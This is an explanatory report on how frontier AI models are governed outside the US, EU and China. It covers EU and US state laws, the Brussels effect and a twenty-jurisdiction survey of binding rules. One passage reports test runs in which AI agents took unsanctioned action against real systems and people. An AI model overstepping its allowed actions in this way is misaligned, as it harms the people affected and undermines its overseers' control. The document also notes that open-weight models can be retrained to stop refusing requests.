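# Who oversees frontier AI models outside the United States and the European Union

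## Who can make rules for an AI model used worldwide

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the base for many products. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and people in nearly every country use them. The European Union (EU) and a few US states have passed laws aimed at the companies that train these models. Most of the world's people live elsewhere, under governments that had no part in building the models or writing those laws, and it is unclear who, if anyone, oversees frontier models on their behalf.

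Writers commonly use two labels for these other countries. "Global South" is shorthand for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia, though the group is very mixed and sources differ on which countries it includes. An "AI middle power" is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence as a market or rule-maker. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) puts Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil in that group alongside France, Japan and the United Kingdom, because it sorts jurisdictions by their position in the AI economy, not by wealth.

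### How one model reaches users in another country

A model's developer is the organisation that trains it and sets its capabilities and safeguards. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer uses to generate everything the user reads. That computer can be in Virginia while the user is in Accra.

The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's own app or website. The user's question goes to servers that the developer owns or rents, where the model produces an answer that is sent back. The developer controls every step except the question. It picks the version of the model, sets the filters around it, writes the terms of use, keeps the logs and can close the user's account.

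A programming interface (API) gives other software access to the model. A bank in Accra can use one to send its customers' questions to the developer's servers, usually with its own instructions added. The developer still runs the model and can cut off the bank's access, but it doesn't deal directly with the customers.

The customer sees a local company's product, in this case the bank's help desk. The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or service. It chooses the task, the language, the warnings and whether staff check the answers. It cannot change what the developer taught the model, and the customer may not know who the developer is.

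*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference in China, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Anyone with the hardware can run a copy without any connection to the developer. The developer cannot update or withdraw that copy or see what users ask it, and a technically able user can retrain it until it stops refusing requests.

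Whether a safeguard reaches users in other countries depends on whether it is built into the model or into the service around it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists measures of both kinds that could stop a system from producing sexual images of people without their consent. Cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse work inside the model, while filtering questions and answers and detecting abusive accounts work in the service. An app user in Accra gets both kinds. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards inside the model, which retraining can undo. According to the regulation's preamble, what is expected of a company after people get around a safeguard depends partly on how the company released the system.

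### Safeguards cross the border and a regulator's powers stop there

Training determines what a model can do, and every system built on the model inherits those capabilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can make it, and if it can, people can make it wherever the model is available. Safety work in California therefore directly affects how well users are protected in other countries, even those that never asked for it.

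A regulator in one of those countries has no control over the decision. Schwab and colleagues write that it must govern models from companies "it cannot license or tax", which is a slight overstatement because a state can tax sales to its residents, order local networks to block a website and punish a local deployer. But none of these powers lets it control how the model is trained.

A regulator cannot learn much about a model's dangers from a single product. Finding them takes model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, including deliberate attempts to make it fail (red-teaming). AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies, test advanced models but usually have no power to order changes. In July 2026 one of them, the UK AI Security Institute, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little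 supervision) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A banking supervisor who looked only at a help-desk chatbot would have had little chance of discovering this behaviour.

The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, concludes that states without a frontier developer would do better to govern how people deploy models than to try to constrain how companies build them. This is sound advice for a clinic's chatbot, where requiring a nurse to check every answer may prevent more harm than any change to the model. It helps much less when the danger comes from the model's capabilities, or when there is no local deployer to regulate, as with a foreign app or a downloaded model.

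### The rules where they are strongest

A binding duty is a legal obligation that is in force and that somebody can enforce. Guidance, strategies and unpassed bills are not binding duties. Neither are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that companies make but are not legally required to keep.

The EU's AI Act has the most developed set of binding duties for general-purpose models. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to any company that places such a model on the EU market, whether the company is "within the Union or in a third country". A company's duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training the model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

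The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets the lower threshold at 10²³ operations for models that can generate language. Above it, a developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must also notify the Commission, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents, which are broadly events in which an AI system contributes to death, serious harm, major disruption or a serious breach of rights. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) also requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic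 risks "at Union level". All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

The 10²⁵ threshold is already becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) traced it to the technology of 2023 and reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission is reviewing it. Computation measures the effort put into training a model, which is only a rough guide to the model's danger. Qiao and colleagues instead define frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed number. That is closer to what regulators care about, but harder for companies to plan around, because they can budget for computation before training a model but can't yet know its capabilities.

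For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this against model developers. Its AI Office, the unit that supervises them, gained that power on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the powers as an escalating sequence:

- Under Article 91 the office can demand documents and information.
- If those do not suffice, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model and even its source code.
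- Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply, to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet would exceed 9 billion euros. Refusing information or access carries a lower maximum of 1 percent or 7.5 million euros. The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to show that they comply with the binding duties. Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed when Christoph wrote in May.

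In the same summer, the EU loosened other parts of the Act through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The dates for the duties on developers of general-purpose models did not change. The omnibus also expanded the AI Office's powers. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the office has exclusive authority, except in some sectors, over AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, and it can inspect remotely or on site. The office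 therefore supervises a developer's own chatbot app, while national authorities usually supervise a bank's help desk built on the same model.

The EU wrote these rules without being home to a developer of the largest models. Using published estimates of training computation, Schwab and colleagues found that no developer headquartered in the EU had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026; France's Mistral AI falls below that threshold. The threshold is California's and is ten times the EU's own, so European models may still be subject to the heavier EU duties. The EU has influence over American and Chinese companies because they want to sell in its market. Some companies follow EU rules worldwide because separate versions would cost more. This is known as the Brussels effect, and whether it helps people elsewhere is disputed.

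In the United States, the states have acted ahead of Congress. California's SB 53 came first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling "catastrophic risk", which means the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and every frontier developer must state which languages the model supports. Large developers choose their own danger thresholds, but the state requires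 them to disclose those thresholds and not to mislead anyone about whether they keep to them.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and that it creates an office in the state's financial regulator with power to write further rules. The New York State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a risk-management publisher.

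Illinois will require large developers to pay a third party to audit them every year from 2028, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish the auditor's report with redactions. An independent audit is usually a structured check of a particular AI system by someone other than the organisation that built or runs it. The Illinois audit is narrower because it checks whether the company met the law's requirements, including that it follow its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

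| Law | Models with the heaviest duties | Time to report the gravest incidents | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (European Union; European Commission) | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 (AGORA) | Above 10²⁶, developer's revenue over $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
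| New York RAISE Act (New York State Senate) | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly) | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

State penalties are small compared with European ones. The maximum in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the same figures for New York. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency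 Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have together set a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models in those states and across the country.

China, like the US and the EU, regulates its frontier AI developers. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China is responsible for the content the service generates. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Rules on labelling AI-made content followed in September 2025. The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover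 someone in Nairobi who downloads a Chinese model. That model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to do so for the Chinese market.

### What a regulator needs

Regulatory capacity means the legal powers, information, technical staff and leverage over companies that a state needs to oversee a model. A lower-capacity jurisdiction is a country or region that lacks at least one of these. Many are poor, but a rich state with good engineers also counts as one if it has no applicable law.

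An invented case shows how the parts depend on one another. A father in a mid-sized African country asks a foreign company's chatbot app, in his first language, how much malaria medicine to give his daughter. The app gives him a figure three times the right dose. She spends nine days in hospital, and he complains to the country's data protection authority, which has forty staff.

A data protection authority that receives a complaint about bad advice from an AI model must first find a legal power to act, because its statute covers personal data. The consumer protection agency may have a stronger legal basis, provided its law extends to free digital services and to companies with no local office. Nobody has tested either point in court. If each agency decides that the case belongs to the other, the complaint goes no further.

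Suppose the consumer agency takes the case. It would need the record of the conversation, the version of the model that answered, the filters that were running and any tests the company had done on medical questions in that language. The father may have a screenshot, but the company has the rest. EU officials in Brussels could demand the company's test results and fine it for refusing, while the agency can only ask for them. The American reporting rules would not help either. The girl's injury is severe enough to meet the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which Schwab and colleagues adopt and which includes serious harm to health. But it falls far below California's threshold of more than 50 people, so the company would not have to report it there.

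The agency also needs technical staff. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and the company may have updated the model since. Someone has to ask the question a few hundred times, in the father's language and in English, and work out whether the fault lies in the training, the filters or the way he phrased it. His language may be a low-resource language, one with little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Errors are more likely in such a language, and the agency won't have a ready-made test to run. People who can do this work are scarce even in Brussels. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced for its mandate and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

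Even if the agency proves its case, it needs a way to make the company comply. The company has no office, employees or bank account in the country, and earns very little there. It might fix the fault out of decency or fear of bad press, but it might also ignore the fine or withdraw the app. The agency could ask the telecoms regulator to block the service, but that would cut off every student and shopkeeper who uses it and would not affect copies of open-weight models already on local machines.

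If a local pharmacy chain had put the same model into its own app, the agency would have had an address, a manager it could summon and perhaps a licence it could threaten to revoke. It might have got the app taken offline within a week, but the model would have kept giving the same dosage advice to everyone who used it some other way.

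## Do EU and US rules protect people in other countries?

The consumer agency in that invented case would have less to do if European or American rules had already made the chatbot safer for everyone who uses it. Some supporters of strict rules in large markets expect the rules to have this effect. If they are right, a country with little capacity to regulate gets much of the protection without passing a law.

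### The Brussels effect in data protection

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* describes the Brussels effect, a theory the legal scholar Anu Bradford proposed to explain why businesses so often comply with EU requirements. According to the theory, a global company would rather meet a strict EU rule than lose the EU's market of about 450 million mostly well-off consumers. Meeting the rule often means rebuilding something the company uses everywhere, and running the old version alongside the new one costs extra. The company therefore sells the stricter product worldwide, including to people in countries that never passed the rule.

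The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Once companies had rebuilt their systems for collecting data, storing it and asking for consent, they had no economic reason to maintain a weaker system for people outside the EU.

The Brussels effect is called de facto when companies follow EU rules outside the EU, and de jure when other governments copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) studied the AI Act while it was still a proposal and tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of it. They thought the de facto effect was particularly likely among large US technology companies with "high-risk" systems. Nobody can check that prediction yet, because the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply, and the current dispute is about them.

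### Can a company comply in one market only?

In *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (2026), Christoph argued that a company can vary its AI compliance by market in a way it could not with data protection. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, the company can use the same trained model everywhere but vary the risk assessments and disclosures, giving European customers full documentation and other customers the minimum. Running two tiers costs little because building the model is the expensive part, and the company has already paid for that.

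Iradukunda had argued nearly the opposite in October 2025, in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety*, a post for the ILINA Program. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice all apply to the model, not to the products built with it. Since customising a model for each market is expensive, Iradukunda expects companies that sign the code to follow it, in effect, worldwide.

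Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules on reducing risk may eventually force changes to the model itself, provided the EU specifies them early enough. Iradukunda's claim covers only companies that sign the code. They still disagree about how much the code changes models. Signatories promise to apply safety mitigations throughout a model's life and to decide, based on risk, whether to develop, sell or use it at all, which supports Iradukunda's claim. But the code's safety chapter also covers risk assessments, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that judges its model's risks acceptable could meet much of the chapter with documents. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can show its compliance in its own way,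 according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

Lawyers who advise AI companies lean towards Iradukunda's view on cost. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* says companies will have to build some compliance measures into the model, and serving different models in different places often takes too much computing power. The law firm gives a change by Anthropic as an example of a global one. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the Act. Readers won't notice the watermark, but software will be able to detect it.

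That decision probably has more to do with the Act's reach than with the cost of a second model. Watermarks of this kind slightly shift the model's choice of words as it writes, so a company could presumably switch them off for some countries without retraining anything. But the Act also covers AI systems from outside the EU when people use their output inside it. Slaughter and May give the example of content made in the US, India or China that someone then shares on social media in the EU. A company cannot know whether a paragraph its chatbot writes for a student in Accra will end up in Berlin. The European Commission has said that incidental or unforeseeable use should not by itself trigger the duties, but the firm finds it unclear how a company could rely on this. The rule about output applies to AI systems, while the separate duties on general-purpose models depend on whether the company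 places the model on the EU market. Those duties therefore give the company no similar reason to treat every user as if they might be in the EU.

A company can also keep a model out of Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11 percent of them later in the EU than in the US, or not at all, and did the same with 7 percent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. So data protection law, the standard example of the Brussels effect, has also led AI companies to treat Europe separately. If a company keeps a model out of Europe, European rules give it no reason to change that model for users elsewhere. The practice has become rarer, and the companies delayed or withheld no public releases in the first five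 months of 2026. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but its data end before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

Other evidence of spillover is weaker. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reports that nearly half the companies citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. But a company can easily cite a law without changing its products. It is also unclear how much EU rules have protected Europeans themselves so far. Chandler's *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows* (2026) reported that leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral consistently broke EU law in a study.

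### When two tiers pay

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to 20 million people in the EU and 100 million elsewhere, and the EU imposes a new duty on it. The company will comply only in the EU if doing so saves more than the cost of keeping the two markets separate.

| Duty | Yearly saving from skipping it outside the EU | Yearly cost of keeping the markets apart | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
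| Train the model to refuse help with weapons | $5 million in sales that refusals would lose | $60 million to train, test and host a second model | Same for everyone |
| Run a filter on every answer | $12 million in computing | $1 million for country settings | EU only |
| Staff a complaints desk | $30 million in wages | $1 million to check where users live | EU only |
| Publish a safety report | Nothing, since the report exists | $100,000 to block foreign readers | Same for everyone |

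The filter is a difficult case for both sides of the dispute because it could prevent as much harm as the training does, but the company can vary it by country almost as easily as it can vary paperwork.

The result for refusal training also depends on the assumption, which may be wrong, that a second version would cost $60 million, the price of building and running a separate model. If the company could instead retrain the finished model briefly to refuse less and host that version for $3 million a year, it would save money by selling the less careful version outside Europe. Even at $60 million, it would sell that version if customers elsewhere would pay $80 million more for a model with fewer refusals. Reputation is a reason not to do this, since a company may not want headlines about a dangerous version for poor countries.

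### Which duties travel

Of the EU's duties on the largest models, reducing systemic risk and protecting the model against cyberattack are the most likely to help people elsewhere. Reducing risk can change the model itself, and a company usually keeps the same weights for all its markets. Security matters everywhere because a thief who steals the weights can use them against anyone. Testing helps if the developer then fixes what it finds, but the benefit is uneven. Tests in English and French may reveal faults that also matter in Accra, but the EU's duties give a developer little reason to test malaria advice in the father's first language.

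Regulators mostly don't share the documents written for them, but anyone can read the published ones. The agency could therefore read the training summaries that the EU requires and the safety frameworks that California requires. California also requires a list of supported languages, so the agency could at least check whether the company had ever claimed to support the father's language, which might matter in a consumer protection case.

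Remedies protect people in other countries less than other parts of the rules do. If the AI Office orders a company to withdraw a model, the order applies only to the EU market, and the company can go on selling the same model in Africa. Any fine is paid to the EU.

The American state laws mostly require developers to publish information, report and undergo audits, so they change models less directly than the EU's rules can. They affect models mainly by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. But they apply where many frontier companies work, and a company can leave a foreign market more easily than it can move its laboratory. Having these companies in the country also lets the US government cut off foreigners' access to their models. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable, a widely available model, and suggests that American security concerns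 may now limit European access more than regulation does.

### Whose injuries count, and who hears about them

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market". The risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen meets that test wherever the outbreak begins, but the risk that a model gives wrong malaria doses in a language few Europeans speak probably doesn't.

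The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader, because it does not specify where the injured person must be. A developer might therefore have to report the girl's nine days in hospital to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities inside the EU. The Act does not require anyone to pass the report on to the country where she fell ill.

California's definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths and injuries without mentioning nationality or place. A cyberattack that killed sixty people in Lagos could therefore qualify if a frontier model had carried it out without meaningful human oversight. The developer would report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority. That could in principle be a foreign police force, but the law doesn't require it to be. Developers covered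 by the New York and Illinois laws also report to state officials. A foreign agency would hear of an incident only if the company or one of these officials chose to tell it.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, many of them from Chinese developers, further weaken the protection that EU and US rules give people elsewhere. Everyone downloads the same model, so any safeguard the developer trains into it before release reaches all of them. But users can retrain the model to remove that safeguard, and if the EU's AI Office ordered a recall, copies already downloaded in other countries would still work.

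The market pressure is also weaker, because the Brussels effect works only when a company would lose a lot of money by leaving Europe. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing directly from downloads, and one that sells mainly in China may have little European revenue to lose. China's rules do not make up for this, because they do not cover downloads abroad.

Some models may also be too small for the EU's heavier duties. Slaughter and May point to distillation, in which a "student" model learns many of the abilities of a larger "teacher". The EU's guidelines do not count the computation used to train the teacher. A capable student could therefore fall below the threshold for those duties, and if its developer releases the weights, people can run it on modest hardware. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but only after somebody notices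 the model.

How much these rules protect people in other countries depends on the danger. Someone planning an attack will look for the least restricted model, so a safeguard that only some developers adopt offers limited protection. The father with a sick daughter will use whichever app he has. If its maker chose a free open-weight model to save money, European rules may not have influenced that model at all.

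### Should other countries try to influence how models are built?

If spillover is partial, countries outside the US and China can try to strengthen it by regulating developers themselves. Leicht argued in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) that this is a mistake. He was writing mainly for AI safety advocates, who had lobbied middle powers (he includes the EU) to pass laws or treaties constraining American developers.

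He accepts that companies cannot feasibly build wholly separate products for each market, and he calls the safety chapter of the EU's code a very effective tool. His objection is political, because he expects companies to enlist the US administration and use their own economic power to get round a European rule once it becomes a real burden. He also thinks the GDPR succeeded because it came early, when few politicians were paying attention. US officials now watch for foreign rules on the country's technology companies and resist each new one sooner.

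Leicht adds that the attempt does harm because it lets American opponents dismiss AI safety as a European import and uses governments' scarce bargaining power on a global cause when their voters want them to look after national interests. He wants safety advocates to work on defences against criminals who use AI, the economic damage that automation could do to countries without their own AI companies, and the risk that uneven access to AI will cause conflicts. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the related argument that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

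*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that many of the harms Africans experience come from how institutions deploy AI in particular societies, while most international safety work focuses on model capabilities.

Forethought, a research organisation, disagrees with Leicht that middle powers should give up influence over AI development. It wants them to preserve as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to ensure that any superintelligent AI refuses to help the US or China disempower them, which is a demand about how companies train their models. The organisations Conjecture and ControlAI go further. As Leicht describes their plan, middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to get their way. He considers the organisations honest about what their plan would take, but thinks it is unworkable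 because any member of the coalition would gain a great deal by deserting it.

Schwab and colleagues reply more cautiously that there is not yet enough published evidence to settle Leicht's case, and that duties on deployers cannot simply replace duties on developers. Since Leicht wrote, Anthropic's watermark has shown that EU law can still change a frontier company's product worldwide. But the company could tolerate that change, and Leicht's prediction concerns rules that hurt companies. The AI Office has had its powers only since August, which is too short a time to judge.

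A country like the one in the invented case can easily follow Leicht's advice to concentrate on hospitals, banks and pharmacies, because it has little leverage over developers to give up. But it would then depend on the EU, California and the companies to oversee the model itself. If Leicht is right about the EU, the country would lose part of the protection it was counting on.

### Copying the law

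Governments can also model their own laws on the AI Act, as many did with the GDPR. EU policymakers intended the Act as a blueprint, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, which argues that a law must be good before others will treat it as a model. Few countries have copied it so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, where analysts doubt that the state has the means to enforce its new rules. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which countries pursue shared goals in their own ways and learn from one another's results.

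Kenya and Ethiopia are among the countries whose AI bills follow the EU in sorting systems by risk, banning the riskiest and setting requirements for others. The law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u object to this borrowing in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). Many African countries passed data protection laws, often modelled on European ones, but never set up an authority to enforce them or left it without resources. Yilma and Mutung'u expect the same to happen with AI laws. The EU wrote its Act for mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. The two scholars still want African AI laws, but they want governments to ask first how companies and public services use AI in their countries, who controls the data and who bears the harm.

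A copied law might also do harm if a government enforced it. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) warns that licensing schemes and intrusive reporting rules could threaten human rights in Nairobi or Brasília, stifle local start-ups and slow the spread of useful tools. He says developing countries worry more about "missed use", meaning the health, farming and education benefits they may never get. Local firms would bear most of this burden, as they have no European compliance department.

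In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 policy documents from the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC and the G20. They argue that different rules can achieve the same goal. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, the EU relies on legal compliance, while ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users. The documents are good evidence that these bodies share priorities, but weak evidence that the results are equal, because a voluntary standard does little against a foreign company that ignores it.

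There is still a case for other countries to borrow from EU rules. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* proposes a joint framework that would draw on the EU's regulatory experience and on African principles such as ubuntu, which puts the community's needs ahead of maximum profit. Christoph's argument about divisible compliance suggests a more practical reason. A company that has already written a full set of safety documents for the EU could give Kenya a copy with little extra work. A Kenyan law that required the same documents in the same format would be much easier to comply with than one that required something new, and would give companies less reason to leave the market. Kenya could adopt that requirement and leave out the parts of the EU's AI Act that need a large regulator. It would still need companies to cooperate, and staff who could tell from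 the documents whether anyone had tested the model in Swahili.

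## What the law requires outside the US, EU and China

Many countries, including Kenya, write rules for AI even though they have no frontier developer. In the summer of 2026, Schwab and colleagues reviewed the statutes, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions to find out what such countries have put into law. They collected every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

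Of the 382 provisions found in the sampled jurisdictions, only 85 are binding law in force, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Outside the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample whose binding rules apply to the companies that build the models.

### How the researchers searched

The sample covers the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Five researchers divided these jurisdictions among themselves and worked from 8 June to 30 July 2026. They began with the OECD and UNESCO inventories of AI policy, then searched official gazettes, statute databases, and ministry and regulator websites. They did not accept summaries or news reports as evidence of a law's contents.

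The researchers included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI. They also included documents whose rules responded to a danger specific to such models, such as voice cloning or help with making biological weapons. They made one record for each relevant section, noting who had to act, how firm the wording was and whether the document was binding. Anthropic's model Claude Opus helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each of these against the original text.

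Showing that a country has no rule is harder than showing that it has one. Most trackers of AI law do not make clear whether a country has no rule or nobody looked for one. Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher checked every type of source for that jurisdiction and an outside expert reviewed the result without pointing to another document. A better search could still overturn such a finding.

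The dataset contains 205 confirmed absences. The mapping covers four areas in each of 23 places, counting Dubai, Dubai's financial centre and New South Wales separately, which makes only 92 combinations. Many of the 205 absences must therefore be gaps in single documents, so the results by jurisdiction are more informative.

The sample over-represents richer states. Fourteen of the twenty belong to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, only three are in sub-Saharan Africa, and none is a low-income country. The study selected jurisdictions partly for the languages its researchers could read, and it warns against generalising from the results. Malawi and Mozambique are unlikely to have more binding AI law than Kenya and Nigeria, so a worldwide count would probably show an even larger share of countries with no such law. The study's four areas are also based on EU, OECD and G7 texts, which favours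 the EU in the comparison.

### Where the binding rules are

Schwab and colleagues count ten of the twenty jurisdictions as having no binding provision of their own. The paper names nine of them: Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria, South Africa, and France and Germany, where EU law applies directly. The tenth is presumably the UAE, whose only two binding provisions cover a single financial free zone in Dubai. Excluding France and Germany, eight of the twenty have no binding national rule written with general-purpose AI in mind.

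The amount a government publishes is a poor guide to how much it requires.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions found | Binding | What the binding ones cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | Online platforms and crime |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | Personal data in one Dubai free zone |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | |
| India | 20 | 1 | Online intermediaries, such as social media sites |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | AI businesses, including developers |
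| Israel | 8 | 0 | |

Most of the binding rules outside the EU and South Korea apply to people or companies that an older law already covered. The UK's twelve binding rules are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them puts a duty on a model's developer. An Australian online safety standard binds companies that supply internet services. Brazil's eighteen come from criminal law, its election court's rules on synthetic campaign material, and a resolution on how its courts use AI. These rules may well protect people, but they don't require changes to the model itself.

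Governments gave public authorities 46 percent of the duties to assess large-scale risks, but none of those provisions requires the authority to examine a model before its release. Fewer than a quarter of all the assessment provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority. In most of these jurisdictions, a company could find and document a serious danger in its model without having to report it to an authority.

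Only six of the 136 provisions on testing are binding, and four of those six require an actual check. One of the four assigns the check to the EU's AI Office, and another requires Brazilian courts to have the impact assessments of their AI audited. Schwab and colleagues count the other two, one in the EU and one in South Korea, as applying to the company that built the model, though the Korean one is doubtful.

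The non-binding provisions on testing are also undemanding. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, while thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Most name a type of test but not the result needed to pass. The most direct way to judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon is to measure how much it adds to what a user could already do. Only two provisions call for this, one in the EU's code of practice and one in the UK AI Security Institute's description of its methods.

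Governments have been more willing to ban things. Of the 127 prohibitions in the dataset, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid an ability and 13 forbid an outcome. A regulator can test a model for a forbidden ability before release, but it can usually punish a forbidden use only after it happens. The bans concentrate on manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where older law had already forbidden much of the conduct. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. There may be more bans in defence and national security law, which the dataset leaves out because so much of it is secret.

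Enforcement is another weakness, as 56 percent of the prohibitions include no means of detecting a breach. The share is higher among absolute bans (27 of 39) than among conditional ones. This is because absolute bans tend to appear in criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and the police, while conditional bans tend to appear in regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

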